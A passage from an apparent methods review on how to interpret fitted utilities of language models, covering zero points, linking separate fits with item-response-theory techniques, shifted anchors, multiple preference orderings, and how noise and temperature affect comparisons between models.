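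The model can say which of two experiences left it "more happy / less sad" if both were good, both were bad or one was good and the other bad. Its answer therefore doesn't fix the zero point, and neither does any other choice between single outcomes. Williams reports that the researchers used a separate technique to locate an absolute zero, which gave the utilities positive or negative signs, but he doesn't describe its steps. He also mentions comparisons between bundles, which suggested that the sizes of utility differences carry information as well as their order. Bundles could supply a zero point in the way shown above, but he doesn't connect them to the search for one. Anyone who relies on the signs should check the procedure in the paper's section on evaluating well-being, especially whether it assumes that the utilities of separate experiences can be added together.

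The Center for AI Safety's project site lists values for 18 kinds of interaction but doesn't give their unit or name the language model they describe. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a blog post about the paper, attributes the values to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The next table gives eight of them and shows what would happen if the true zero point were 0.2 higher or lower. A jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules.

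| Kind of interaction | Published value | Zero point 0.2 higher | Zero point 0.2 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 | +2.10 | +2.50 |
| Coding or debugging | +0.70 | +0.50 | +0.90 |
| Legal or compliance tasks | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.33 |
| Handling nonsensical input | −0.04 | −0.24 | +0.16 |
| Writing bad news | −0.12 | −0.32 | +0.08 |
| Doing tedious tasks | −0.33 | −0.53 | −0.13 |
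| User in crisis | −1.34 | −1.54 | −1.14 |
| User attempting jailbreak | −1.63 | −1.83 | −1.43 |

Even if the zero point were off by 1, personal reflection would still be positive and jailbreaks negative, because they are at opposite ends of the scale. Determining the signs of values in the middle requires a more precise zero point, as does calculating ratios that involve small values. For example, coding appears to be 5.4 times as good as legal work, but the ratio would be 3.5 if the zero point were 0.1 lower and 20 if it were 0.1 higher. The study's AI Wellbeing Index, which ranks models by their share of experiences that aren't confidently negative, would also change with the zero point.

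Because the unit is missing, the gap of 1.60 between personal reflection and coding could mean a choice probability of 95% (in noise units) or 87% (if each experience had a variance of 1). The 18 values have a mean of −0.005 and a standard deviation of 1.04, about what standardizing these 18 categories would produce. This may well be a coincidence, since the list is a small selection, but it means we can't tell from the published values alone whether the marked zero is different from an average.

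### How much the other measures support the zero

The study also measures well-being in several other ways, and Ren and colleagues report that these measures agree more closely in larger models. In one of them, the model is given a single transcript and then rates how happy the experience made it feel from 1 to 7, with 4 labelled "neither happy nor unhappy". According to Williams, the correlation between these ratings and the pairwise comparisons averages 0.47 over 42 models.

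A correlation doesn't test the zero point, because adding 5 to every utility leaves the correlation unchanged. The ratings could be used to estimate z by finding the utility that corresponds to a rating of 4, but with a correlation of only 0.47, the estimate depends heavily on the method. Suppose the ratings have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher who predicts ratings from utilities, and finds the utility with a predicted rating of 4, would put the zero point 2.1 standard deviations below the average utility. A researcher who predicts utilities from ratings would put it 0.47 standard deviations below. With a perfect correlation, both would put it 1 standard deviation below.

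The study's evidence from inside the models has the same limit. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple predictors, on the internal activity of 12 open-weight models. The probes predicted which experience a model would prefer with 82.9% accuracy, against 84.6% for the utilities fitted to its choices. This is good evidence that this activity contains information about how the models rank the experiences, but adding the same amount to every utility wouldn't change either figure.

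Behaviour could be a better test. The researchers gave models a tool for ending a conversation, and models used it more often in conversations with low fitted utilities. This negative correlation doesn't show whether use rose sharply just below the proposed zero point, which would support its location, or increased steadily from the best conversations to the worst, which would not. Williams adds that the correlation was much stronger for some models than for others, and that nobody tested for a matching action at the positive end, such as prolonging a good conversation.

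The bundle formula gives a value of z for any three utilities, including those of a respondent with no sense of good and bad, so finding a zero point is not in itself evidence that a model treats some experiences as actually bad. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* argues that finding one does suggest this, because a natural zero shouldn't exist if a model has only relative rankings. Many bundles giving the same z would be evidence, as would a different method giving it too.

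### Whether the zero separates pleasant from unpleasant

Williams, who wrote his critique with support from a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, doubts that the study measures anything like pleasure and displeasure. The fitted utilities might instead reflect preferences (what a model is disposed to pursue) or judgements about what is valuable. People can judge that 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000 without feeling worse. He also points out that the question presupposes that the model can be happy or sad, which might lead it to role-play someone who can.

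These doubts affect what the zero point means even if its location is exactly right. His suggestion about the tool for ending conversations is an example. A language model may have learned which requests are inappropriate, and this judgement could make it both end such conversations and report that they made it sad. The zero would then separate acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. The published values partly fit this explanation, since jailbreaks, fraud and threats are all far below zero. A user in crisis, at −1.34, fits less well because asking for help in a crisis isn't inappropriate, but that value could come from a judgement about the user's feelings. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations with conversations that are sad but appropriate, or cheerful but against the rules.

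Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, are more optimistic. They argue that good empirical work on welfare-like states is possible whatever a model's moral status, and propose three tests:

- whether several measures converge
- whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it
- whether a model fine-tuned to change the state still differs from its original version when both have the same conversation history

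The tests could help rule out role-play confined to one kind of question. But they would support a zero point only if the measures agreed on where it lies, as well as on the order of the experiences.

In the running example, suppose the zero point is 0.5 using "nothing happens", 0.9 using bundles and 0.2 using ratings. The kayak, the horse and $500,000 are good by all three methods and $10 is bad, so a researcher could reasonably report those signs. The horse would be 2.25 to 11 times as good as the kayak, depending on the method, and the researcher should report that range instead of a single ratio.

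## Linking separate fits of the same model

A zero point of 0.5 from one study is of no use in a second study of the same language model until the researcher knows where 0.5 lies on the second scale. Each fit has its own origin and unit, so the researcher has to estimate the positive affine transformation between them. This is called linking, and it relies on outcomes that both studies included. If a shared outcome has utility u in the first fit and u′ in the second, the link is:

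u′ = a·u + b

Estimates of the slope a and the intercept b let the researcher convert every other utility from the first study, including utilities of outcomes the second study did not test.

Educational testers have worked on this problem for decades, because different groups of students often take different tests with some questions in common. They use item response theory, which gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the ability minus the difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with ability and difficulty in place of the two options' utilities.

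Two studies that use the same normalization still need a link. Van der Linden and Barrett (2015), in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, simulated two tests with 20 shared questions, each taken by 10,000 students, and set the mean ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in both groups. One shared question had the same true difficulty in both tests, but its estimated difficulty was −0.84 in one and −1.73 in the other. The second group was abler on average, so the question was further below that group's mean. Two studies that standardize their utilities have the same problem if their outcome sets differ.

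### Matching means and standard deviations

Mean–sigma linking uses only the shared outcomes. The researcher computes their mean m and standard deviation s in the first fit, and m′ and s′ in the second, and then sets:

a = s′/s

b = m′ − a·m

The four gifts in the running example had standardized scores of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 before the asteroid joined the set, and 0.14, 0.37, 0.60 and 0.83 afterwards. Their mean and standard deviation are 0 and 1 in the first list, and 0.49 and 0.26 in the second. The link is therefore z′ = 0.26z + 0.49. This is the same formula derived earlier from the two outcome sets, but here we can calculate it from the gifts' published scores without knowing what else was in either set.

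Two shared outcomes are enough to determine a and b, provided their utilities differ. Ordinary regression would give a different line depending on which study's utilities are used as the predictor, while mean–sigma linking gives the same line in both directions.

The weakness of mean–sigma linking is that it treats well-measured and badly measured outcomes alike. In a simulation, van der Linden and Barrett compare it with an average that gives more weight to the questions that determine the link more precisely. The standard error of the slope was 0.118 with mean–sigma linking and 0.026 with the weighted average. Adding the eleventh and twelfth shared questions, which were poorly measured, made the mean–sigma link less precise. Even the smaller standard error may be too small. The weighted average gave a slope of 1.23, but the simulated abilities had spreads of 2 and 1.5, which implies a true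 slope of 1.33 if these are standard deviations.

An asteroid that the language model always rejects would be a particularly poor choice of shared outcome for linking the two fits, because its utility is poorly determined and would largely set the standard deviation of the utilities in each fit.

### Matching predicted choices

*Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory* (Stocking and Lord, 1982) proposes a method that matches predicted test scores instead of means and standard deviations. For a student of a given ability, each fit predicts how many of the shared questions the student will answer correctly. Stocking and Lord choose the a and b that bring the two predictions as close as possible over a range of abilities.

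To use this method for utilities, a researcher needs something to play the part of the student. The predicted choices among the shared outcomes won't do, because they stay the same whatever a and b are. Instead, the researcher can imagine an extra outcome with utility t on the second study's scale. In noise units, the second fit predicts that it would beat this many of the shared outcomes on average:

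N′(t) = sum of Φ(t − u′) over the shared outcomes

On the first study's scale, the same imaginary outcome has a utility of (t − b)/a, so the first fit predicts:

N(t) = sum of Φ((t − b)/a − u) over the shared outcomes

The researcher then chooses the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared differences between N and N′ over many values of t.

Matching the predictions reduces the influence of extreme outcomes. If the imaginary outcome's utility, t, stays within the range of the gifts' utilities, the imaginary outcome almost always beats the asteroid, whether the asteroid's utility is −4.2 or −90. Stocking and Lord tried both mean–sigma linking and matching the predictions on data from 12 administrations of the SAT, the American college admissions test. Both methods worked well for the verbal questions and most of the mathematics questions. Where mean–sigma linking was unsatisfactory, matching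 the predictions worked better.

### One fit to all the answers

A researcher who has the original answers can pool them and fit one set of utilities instead of linking separate fits. Each shared outcome gets a single utility, and outcomes that appeared in only one study connect to the rest through their comparisons with the shared ones. The fit gives more weight to well-measured outcomes. Van der Linden and Barrett note that testing programmes, which have to link new tests continuously, can't always refit everything. For two studies of a language model, the usual obstacle to pooling will be getting the answers for each pair, whereas linking needs only the published utilities.

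The simplest joint fit assumes both studies have the same amount of noise. The researcher can relax this assumption by using Φ(k(ux − uy)) for the second study's choices, where k is one extra parameter to estimate. A k below 1 means the model answered less consistently in the second study.

The joint fit also assumes that the shared outcomes have the same utilities in both studies. Suppose the model chooses $500,000 over the horse in 84% of answers in one study and 99.9% in the other. If both studies included this pair equally often and the fit had no other evidence about it, the joint fit would put the rate at 92%, a difference of 1.4 noise units. That is wrong for both studies, since the difference is 1 in the first and 3 in the second.

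### How one shifted anchor distorts the link

In this example, two studies share the four gifts. The gifts' utilities in noise units are 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the first study and 0, 1, 2 and 5 in the second. Mean–sigma linking gives a slope of 1.87/1.12 = 1.67 and an intercept of 2 − 1.67 × 1.5 = −0.51. A link based only on $10, the kayak and the horse has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The residuals in the table are the second study's utilities minus the values each link predicts.

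| Outcome | First study | Second study | Residual, all four outcomes | Residual, first three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | 0 | +0.51 | 0 |
| Kayak | 1 | 1 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Horse | 2 | 2 | −0.84 | 0 |
| $500,000 | 3 | 5 | +0.49 | +2 |

With the three-outcome link, one outcome's utility changes by 2 noise units. The four-outcome link spreads this discrepancy over all the outcomes, and the horse has the largest residual even though its utility is 2 in both studies. A researcher who dropped the outcome with the largest residual would therefore drop the horse instead of the outcome that changed.

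The distortion is worse for outcomes outside the shared set. If only the first study included the asteroid, with a utility of −9, the three-outcome link would place it at −9 on the second scale, and the four-outcome link would place it at −15.6.

Matching predicted choices only partly solves the problem. With evenly spaced values of t across the whole scale, it gives a slope of about 1.4 and an intercept of about −0.2. These are closer to 1 and 0 than the values from the mean–sigma link, but a change in one outcome still appears as a change in the unit.

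### Why the numbers can't show which outcome moved

It is tempting to conclude that $500,000 moved and the other gifts stayed put. But each study determines only the differences between its own utilities, up to a unit. All the explanations below therefore predict the same choices in both studies:

| Outcomes assumed not to have moved | Slope and intercept | What appears to have changed |
|---|---|---|
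| $10, kayak and horse | 1 and 0 | $500,000 rose by 2 |
| $10 and $500,000 | 1.67 and 0 | Kayak fell by 0.67, horse by 1.33 |
| Horse and $500,000 | 3 and −4 | $10 rose by 4, kayak by 2 |
| $500,000 only, with the slope set to 1 | 1 and 2 | $10, kayak and horse all fell by 2 |

Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, describe the same problem in testing, where differential item functioning (DIF) means that the relative difficulty of questions differs between groups. In their invented example, pupils at the end of primary school and the start of secondary school answer three arithmetic questions. The difference in difficulty between questions 2 and 3 is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of question 1 relative to them changes. A tester could link the groups through questions 2 and 3, because they form the largest stable set, or through question 1, because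 it is the only one that curriculum experts expect both groups to find easy. Both links fit the data equally well, but with a fixed pass mark, half of the secondary pupils pass under one link and about 10% under the other.

A common rule is that the questions that moved must be a minority. Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, call this an opinion that no data can prove or disprove. They add that under this rule, whether a question counts as moved can depend on the rest of the test. In the example, adding several large sums of money that had also risen by 2 would put the kayak and the horse in the minority, so they would be the ones counted as moved.

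*Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) uses the Gini index, a measure of economic inequality, to align two scales. With the slope set to 1, an intercept of 0 gives the four gifts changes of 0, 0, 0 and 2, which have a Gini index of 0.75. An intercept of 2 gives changes of 2, 2, 2 and 0 (ignoring signs), with an index of 0.25. Choosing the intercept with the higher index identifies $500,000 as the gift that changed, and the researcher doesn't have to name the stable outcomes in advance. But this method still favors explanations with a few large changes, so Bechger and Maris's objection still applies.

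If the language model answers with the same amount of noise in both studies, one noise unit means the same in each, so the slope a must be 1. That rules out the two middle rows of the table, leaving either a rise in the utility of $500,000 or an equal fall in the utility of everything else. This equal-noise assumption is reasonable when both studies use the same model version, question wording and temperature, and treat unusable replies in the same way. It is much less safe if any of these changed.

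With the slope fixed, the researcher can work with pairs of outcomes, as Bechger and colleagues recommend. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the difference in utility in one group from the difference in the other, then divides the result by its standard error. In the running example, the difference changes by 2 for every pair that includes $500,000 and by 0 for every other pair. The gifts therefore form two clusters, one containing $10, the kayak and the horse, and the other containing only $500,000. Distances within a cluster are the same in both groups, so the clusters don't depend on a choice of anchor.

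Clusters in real data can be less tidy. Bechger and colleagues compared two groups of 12-year-olds who had taken the same 15 questions from an intelligence test, 424 of them on a computer and 572 on paper. The questions looked identical in both versions, but about 22% of the pairs of questions differed significantly between the two groups, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The questions seemed to form three clusters, of seven, five and three. A change in how researchers present a forced choice to a language model could have similar effects, even if the wording of the outcomes stays the same.

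Deciding which utilities changed requires information from outside the fits. If the second study's prompt mentioned a budget shortage, a rise in the utility of $500,000 would be easy to explain, whereas an equal fall in the utilities of the three other gifts would be a strange coincidence. A researcher can reasonably prefer the simpler explanation, as long as the report names the outcomes assumed to be stable.

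### Three reasons why a score can change

A new normalization changes scores by an exact affine transformation, so all shared outcomes lie on a straight line when one set of scores is plotted against the other. This happened when the asteroid was added to the set.

Sampling error scatters the points around the line. The scatter is about as large as the standard errors predict, and it halves if both studies collect four times as many answers. Sampling error can also hide real changes. Suppose the model picks $500,000 over the horse in 17 of 20 answers in one study and in all 20 in the other. Given that three of the 40 answers favor the horse, a split between the studies at least this uneven has a 23% chance even if nothing has changed. Yet the true difference in utility between the two options could have grown from 1 to 3 noise units.

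Model misfit means that no set of utilities, under the assumed formula, predicts the choices correctly. The fit is then a compromise that depends on which outcomes and pairs the study included. Collecting more answers doesn't remove the resulting differences between fits, and no affine transformation can undo them.

Suppose a language model answers each question from one of three rankings, with equal probability:

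- canoe, guitar, tent
- guitar, tent, canoe
- tent, canoe, guitar

A model might choose a canoe over a guitar in two thirds of its answers, the guitar over a tent equally often, and the tent over the canoe equally often. A study of only the canoe and the guitar would put the canoe 0.43 noise units ahead. If a second study adds the tent and asks about all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three the same utility, even though the model still chooses the canoe over the guitar in two thirds of answers. Multiplying the first study's utilities by a positive number cannot make them match the second's, because it cannot turn a difference of 0.43 into 0.

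### Evidence for several orderings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) provide evidence in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that real language models behave somewhat like this. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each: choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger US city and the isotope with the longer half-life. They asked about every pair in both orders, with four wordings of the question.

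Chawla and colleagues' test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, then x should beat z at least as often as the larger of those two proportions. Some violations will arise by chance, so they simulated how many to expect from a single ordering with noise. In nearly all cases they found significantly more violations than the simulation predicted, and significant violations remained when they analysed each wording and order separately.

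That result counts against Bradley–Terry and equal-variance Thurstonian models, but not by itself against a Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each outcome, such as the one Mazeika and colleagues fit. Unequal variances can also break strong transitivity. For example, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for x, y and z, with variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 10, give probabilities of 99% for x over y, 62% for y over z and only 74% for x over z. A cycle is stronger evidence, because no Thurstonian model with independent draws can produce one except through sampling error. Chawla and colleagues report a cycle in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

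They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry orderings. For each answer, the mixture draws an ordering according to fitted weights and makes a noisy choice from it. They tested the mixture by hiding all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, predicting the choice probabilities for those pairs from the rest, and repeating this for each fifth. The mixture predicted the hidden pairs' choice probabilities at least as well as a single ordering in most combinations of model and task. The gains were largest for the half-lives and the moral dilemmas, and small or absent for city populations and jokes.

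The number of orderings is less certain than the improvement in prediction. Chawla and colleagues say the gains on cities and jokes are small because the fits there have nearly one ordering, but they estimate more than one ordering for four of the seven models on cities and five of the seven on jokes. They acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several orderings, and that they have no independent evidence for the orderings they infer. Their single-ordering baselines didn't include a Thurstonian model with free variances, so it is unclear how much of the gain such a model would have achieved.

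*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* seems to suggest the opposite. It reports held-out accuracy between 88.9% and 100% for its 28 fits (average 94.4%) and concludes that a single coherent ranking describes each model's choices well in each domain. But held-out accuracy is a weak test of the distances between outcomes, which linking depends on. The outcomes also differ, because many of that study's pairs compare numbers of lives saved, and a single ordering is more plausible for these than for jokes.

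An item makes a poor anchor if its rank differs between orderings. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its inferred orderings, which together have a weight of 41%, and 41st in the ordering with the most weight. If the model placed Denver 41st in all its other answers and made no random errors, Denver would beat every city ranked between those positions in 41% of answers, whatever the city's size. A single-ordering fit would put Denver slightly below the cities it was compared with, so Denver would look large in a study of large cities and small in a study of small ones. Linking the two studies through Denver would misalign their scales.

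### Checks for a published link

A researcher who links two fits should make four checks:

1. **Shared outcomes.** Include at least three, because a line always passes exactly through two and leaves no residuals to examine. Ten or more good anchors, spread across the scale, would be much better.
2. **A plot of one fit against the other.** The shared outcomes should lie close to a straight line. In noise units with equal noise, its slope should be about 1. A bend suggests that the studies used different formulas or that one of them fits badly, and a lone point far from the line suggests a shifted anchor.
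3. **Residuals.** Divide each residual by √(Var(u′) + a²·Var(u)), where Var is again a squared standard error. This ignores the error in the link itself. Among 20 shared outcomes, about one should lie beyond 2 by chance. Several values far beyond 2 suggest that outcomes have moved or that the model fits badly.
4. **A refit without each anchor.** Leave out one shared outcome at a time and compute the link again.

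In the example with the shifted anchor, the last check gives:

| Outcome left out | Slope | Intercept | Largest remaining residual, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | −0.51 | 0.84 |
| $10 | 2.08 | −1.50 | 0.67 |
| Kayak | 1.65 | −0.41 | 0.88 |
| Horse | 1.73 | −0.31 | 0.42 |
| $500,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The residuals all disappear only when $500,000 is left out. If two anchors had shifted, leaving out one at a time might not reveal either, so the researcher should also leave out whole groups, such as all the sums of money. If the slope changes substantially, the researcher should publish both links and state which outcomes must be stable for each link to hold.

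## Comparing the utilities of different models

A researcher can link two fits of one language model because most of its utilities should be the same in both. The researcher cannot assume this for two different models, even with the same outcome set, question and temperature. To claim that one model cares more than another about money, the researcher needs another source for a common unit.

Here are three invented models, with their utilities in noise units:

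| Outcome | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Horse | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Kayak | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asteroid | −9 | −1 | −2 |

P and Q choose identically among the four gifts and differ only over the asteroid. Q picks the asteroid over $10 in 16% of answers, while P almost never does. R's utilities are double Q's, so R ranks the outcomes in the same order with the same relative spacing but answers more consistently. It picks the kayak over $10 in 98% of answers, compared with 84% for Q.

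### The same choices under four conventions

The next table compares two distances, from $10 up to $500,000 and from $10 down to the asteroid:

| Convention | $10 to $500,000: P, Q, R | Asteroid to $10: P, Q, R |
|---|---|---|
| Noise units | 3, 3, 6 | 9, 1, 2 |
| Standardized over all five outcomes | 0.69, 2.12, 2.12 | 2.08, 0.71, 0.71 |
| $10 at 0, $500,000 at 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Asteroid at 0, $500,000 at 1 | 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 |

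Standardizing makes the utility gap between $10 and $500,000 appear three times as large for Q as for P, although both models pick $500,000 in 99.9% of answers. The difference comes entirely from the asteroid, which gives P's utilities a standard deviation of 4.32 and Q's a standard deviation of 1.41. Anchoring on the two sums of money makes the money gap equal by definition, and the models then differ on the asteroid, which scores −3 for P and −0.33 for Q. Anchoring on the asteroid and $500,000 again makes the money gap three times as large for Q as for P.

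In practice, the size of this difference would also depend on the software. If P rejects the asteroid in all 20 answers, the strong penalty from the earlier example (τ = 1) gives the asteroid a utility of −1.76 instead of −9. With this penalty, the standardized money gap is 1.83 for P and about 2.16 for Q, so most of the apparent difference disappears.

Model R chooses more consistently than model Q. Standardizing or anchoring their utilities hides this difference. Noise units show it, but they also make all of R's preferences look twice as strong as Q's.

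### Why noise and strength of preference look the same

Suppose all models shared a scale of preference strength. Let Δ be the difference between two outcomes and σ the standard deviation of a model's noise, both measured on that scale. The fitted difference in noise units is Δ/σ. R's money gap of 6 could come from Δ = 6 and σ = 1, or from Δ = 3 and σ = 0.5. In the second case, if Q's σ is 1, R values money as much as Q does and is half as noisy. No number of forced choices can distinguish the two cases.

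Market researchers faced this problem when studying consumer choices. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned that the unit of the utility scale in their field's standard choice model is inversely related to the error variance, and that few users of the model recognized this. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes an argument that much of the variation between consumers is a pure scale effect, in which one person's weights on price, quality and so on are all larger or smaller than another's by the same factor. On that view, some consumers choose more randomly than others, but a consumer who cared half as much about everything would produce the same data as one who chose more randomly.

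Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, shows that a difference in unexplained variation between groups can be mistaken for a difference in effects. He studied the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists to associate professor. In separate regressions, each additional published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, a statistically significant difference. Each coefficient is an underlying effect divided by the amount of unexplained variation in that group, and there was reason to think that women's careers varied more for reasons outside the data. The difference could therefore appear even if departments gave women and men equal credit for their articles.

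A model that lets both the effects and the noise differ between the groups has no unique solution, so Allison tested a simpler model in which only the noise differs between men and women. The estimated standard deviation of the noise was 26% lower for men than for women, and the test did not reject the model (p = 0.13). Unequal noise was enough to explain the results, although this doesn't prove that departments treated men's and women's articles equally.

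If two models differ only in noise, every fitted difference must change by the same factor. This holds for models Q and R, where every difference doubles. It doesn't hold for P and Q, because the money gap is equal while the distance from $10 to the asteroid is nine times as large for P as for Q. Some relative preference must therefore differ between P and Q. Allison adds that unequal noise can't reverse a sign, so noise alone can't explain why one model prefers the horse to the kayak and another prefers the kayak.

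The problem remains when consistency has its own parameter. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) estimates how sensitive a language model's choices are to expected utility. The data determine only the product of this sensitivity and the differences in expected utility, so Helzner needs a convention that fixes the ends of the utility scale. In the example, setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 gives sensitivities of 12 for P, 4 for Q and 8 for R. P looks three times as sensitive as Q, although they choose identically among the gifts. Helzner therefore limits his claims to comparisons within one design and does not rank models against each other.

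### What changes a model's noise

The sampling temperature is the simplest case. The software calculates a language model's answer probabilities from scores called logits. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this step is exactly a random-utility model, with the logits as utilities and the temperature τ as the scale of the noise. When the model answers with a single letter, and leaving any position habit aside:

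log-odds of A over B = (logit of A − logit of B) / τ

Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. If researchers measured Q at a temperature of 1, then at 0.5 it would pick the kayak over $10 in 97% of answers, almost the same as R's 98%. So R could be little more than Q at a lower temperature, and it would be odd to say that lowering the temperature had doubled the value of a kayak.

Two models can differ in how noisy their choices are even when run at the same temperature. Buchanan and Foster write each logit as κ times a utility, plus a constant for the prompt that cancels from every comparison. Choices then depend on κ/τ, where τ is the temperature. The researcher sets τ, but κ is a property of the model. Buchanan and Foster assume that a model's κ stays constant across prompts, and their argument doesn't imply that it is equal across models. Researchers can read the logits of open-weight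 models directly, which removes sampling error but leaves κ unknown.

Some studies conclude that temperature hardly matters, but they compare rankings, which would stay the same even if every utility doubled. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B compare 15 countries on six traits at temperatures from 0 to 0.8, and the rankings correlated at 0.976 or more with those at a temperature of 1. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, compared temperature 0 with each vendor's recommended setting for 11 models, and the models' relative positions barely changed. These results are good reasons to trust rankings across temperatures. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) measured the spread of answers instead, at ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1. Temperature significantly changed both the probability of the most common answer and the overall variety of answers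 in all six settings tested.

Measured preferences also depend on the prompt. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. Moving an option to another position could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third, clearly worse investment could change the strength of preference between the first two, though the order of preference stayed fairly stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that changing the deployment context had a significant effect on choices in 37% of its tests, compared with at most 10% for a change of temperature. A new context may change both what a model prefers and how noisily it answers, and two models may react to it differently. Giving both models the same prompt therefore does not ensure that it affects their noise equally.

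More capable models also tend to be more decisive. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models have more confident preferences on average and fewer preference cycles, with under 1% of sampled triples forming a cycle in the largest models. They interpret the greater confidence as a sign that preferences become more complete as models grow, but less noise around the same preferences would look the same. The cycle rate can't distinguish these explanations, because the chance of a sampled cycle depends only on the choice probabilities. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* likewise found that model size explained more of the variation in the spread of answers than the persona or the departure airport in the prompt did. Much of the difference between a small model's utilities and a large one's, measured in noise units, may therefore reflect capability.

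### Treating noise units as a description of behaviour

One response is to use noise units and claim only what they directly measure, which is how often a model picks one option over another. R picks $10 over the kayak about once in 44 answers, and Q about once in six. Someone who plans to let a model make thousands of such choices may care about these rates, whatever causes them.

Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, defend this approach in reply to Allison. In their view, the problem arises only when a researcher wants to measure a hidden continuous quantity behind a yes-or-no result. If the question is how much an article changes the odds of promotion, 8% and 4% are correct answers for the two groups, and the unequal noise is part of the difference between the groups. They examined 84 studies with a binary outcome that cited the literature on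 this problem. None was explicitly about a hidden quantity, and only 17% arguably involved one worth asking about.

The objection is that fitted utilities belong to the minority of cases in which the hidden quantity can be of real interest, because researchers present them as evidence of what a model values, and few readers care about a choice probability for its own sake. Kuha and Mills themselves list economists' choice models, where the hidden quantity is a difference in utility, among these cases. They quote the statistician Joseph Berkson, who wrote in 1951 that anyone who seriously believes in such a quantity should suggest what it is, so that independent experiments can look for it.

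A defender of noise units can accept this and still correctly say that R is "more decisive" than Q about money at this temperature and with this prompt, though nobody has shown that R values money more. For researchers who want to measure the hidden quantity, Kuha and Mills recommend using several measures. With language models, these could include choices, ratings and the effort a model puts into a task. But the method still requires at least two of the measures to relate to the hidden quantity in the same way in both models, which is another assumption about what the models have in common.

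### Equal variance as equal say

A second group of arguments is based on fairness. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy paper, discusses how someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories against each other. Each theory measures how much better one option is than another in its own unit. The paper proposes a "principle of equal say", under which theories that the person finds equally probable should have equal influence on the decision. It argues that giving every theory the same variance achieves this best, and applies the same reasoning to combining different people's preferences.

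The first argument is geometric. With n options, a theory's values are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Theories that value all options equally have no influence, and they lie on a straight line. If distance is Euclidean, a theory's distance from that line is proportional to the standard deviation of its values, so theories at equal distances have equal variance. Under other distance measures, theories at equal distances have equal ranges or equal average deviations from the median.

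The second argument is based on voting power. A small increase in the probability of a theory should improve the expected result, by that theory's standards, by the same amount whichever theory it is. The paper proves that only equal variance satisfies this consistently. Measuring voting power by how often a theory's preferred option is chosen, regardless of how much is at stake, leads instead to an equal average difference between pairs of options.

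Equal range does worse in an example about Sophie. She gives a 1% probability to a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% to a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad under the first as forcing ten billion people into agony is under the second. Sophie must then tell a murderer the truth even though a lie would save her family. Equal variance gives less weight to a theory that sorts all options into two widely separated groups.

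Applied to language models, equal say is a rule for combining preferences. Suppose P and Q must jointly choose between a horse for certain and a lottery with an 85% chance of $500,000 and a 15% chance of the asteroid. If both follow the expected utility property, the lottery is worth 1.2 noise units to P and 2.4 to Q, compared with 2 for the horse. P therefore prefers the horse and Q the lottery. Adding up their gains and losses gives a different winner depending on the unit:

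| Unit | P's gain from the lottery | Q's gain from the lottery | Sum | Joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise units | −0.80 | +0.40 | −0.40 | Horse |
| $10 and $500,000 as anchors | −0.27 | +0.13 | −0.13 | Horse |
| Standardized over all five outcomes | −0.19 | +0.28 | +0.10 | Lottery |
| Asteroid and $500,000 as anchors | −0.07 | +0.10 | +0.03 | Lottery |

If R replaces Q, the sum in noise units is exactly zero. R has the same trade-offs as Q, but R is more consistent, so it has twice the influence in noise units. Scaling the utilities to equal variance avoids this by giving Q and R the same influence.

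Critics reply that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. If a theory implies that little is at stake, it is a mistake to represent it as though a great deal were. Equal variance would be the same mistake for a language model that is nearly indifferent between all the outcomes, because it would give that model as much influence as one with strong preferences.

The philosophy paper answers by distinguishing three aims: saying how theories really compare, deciding how much influence each should have, and finding a workable common scale for theories that can't really be compared. Its authors disagree about whether equal say is relevant to the first aim, but agree that it is clearly relevant to the other two. This is a good answer for anyone who has to combine the preferences of several models, but it doesn't support the claim that Q cares three times as much as P about money, because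 that claim is about how the models really compare, which falls under the first aim.

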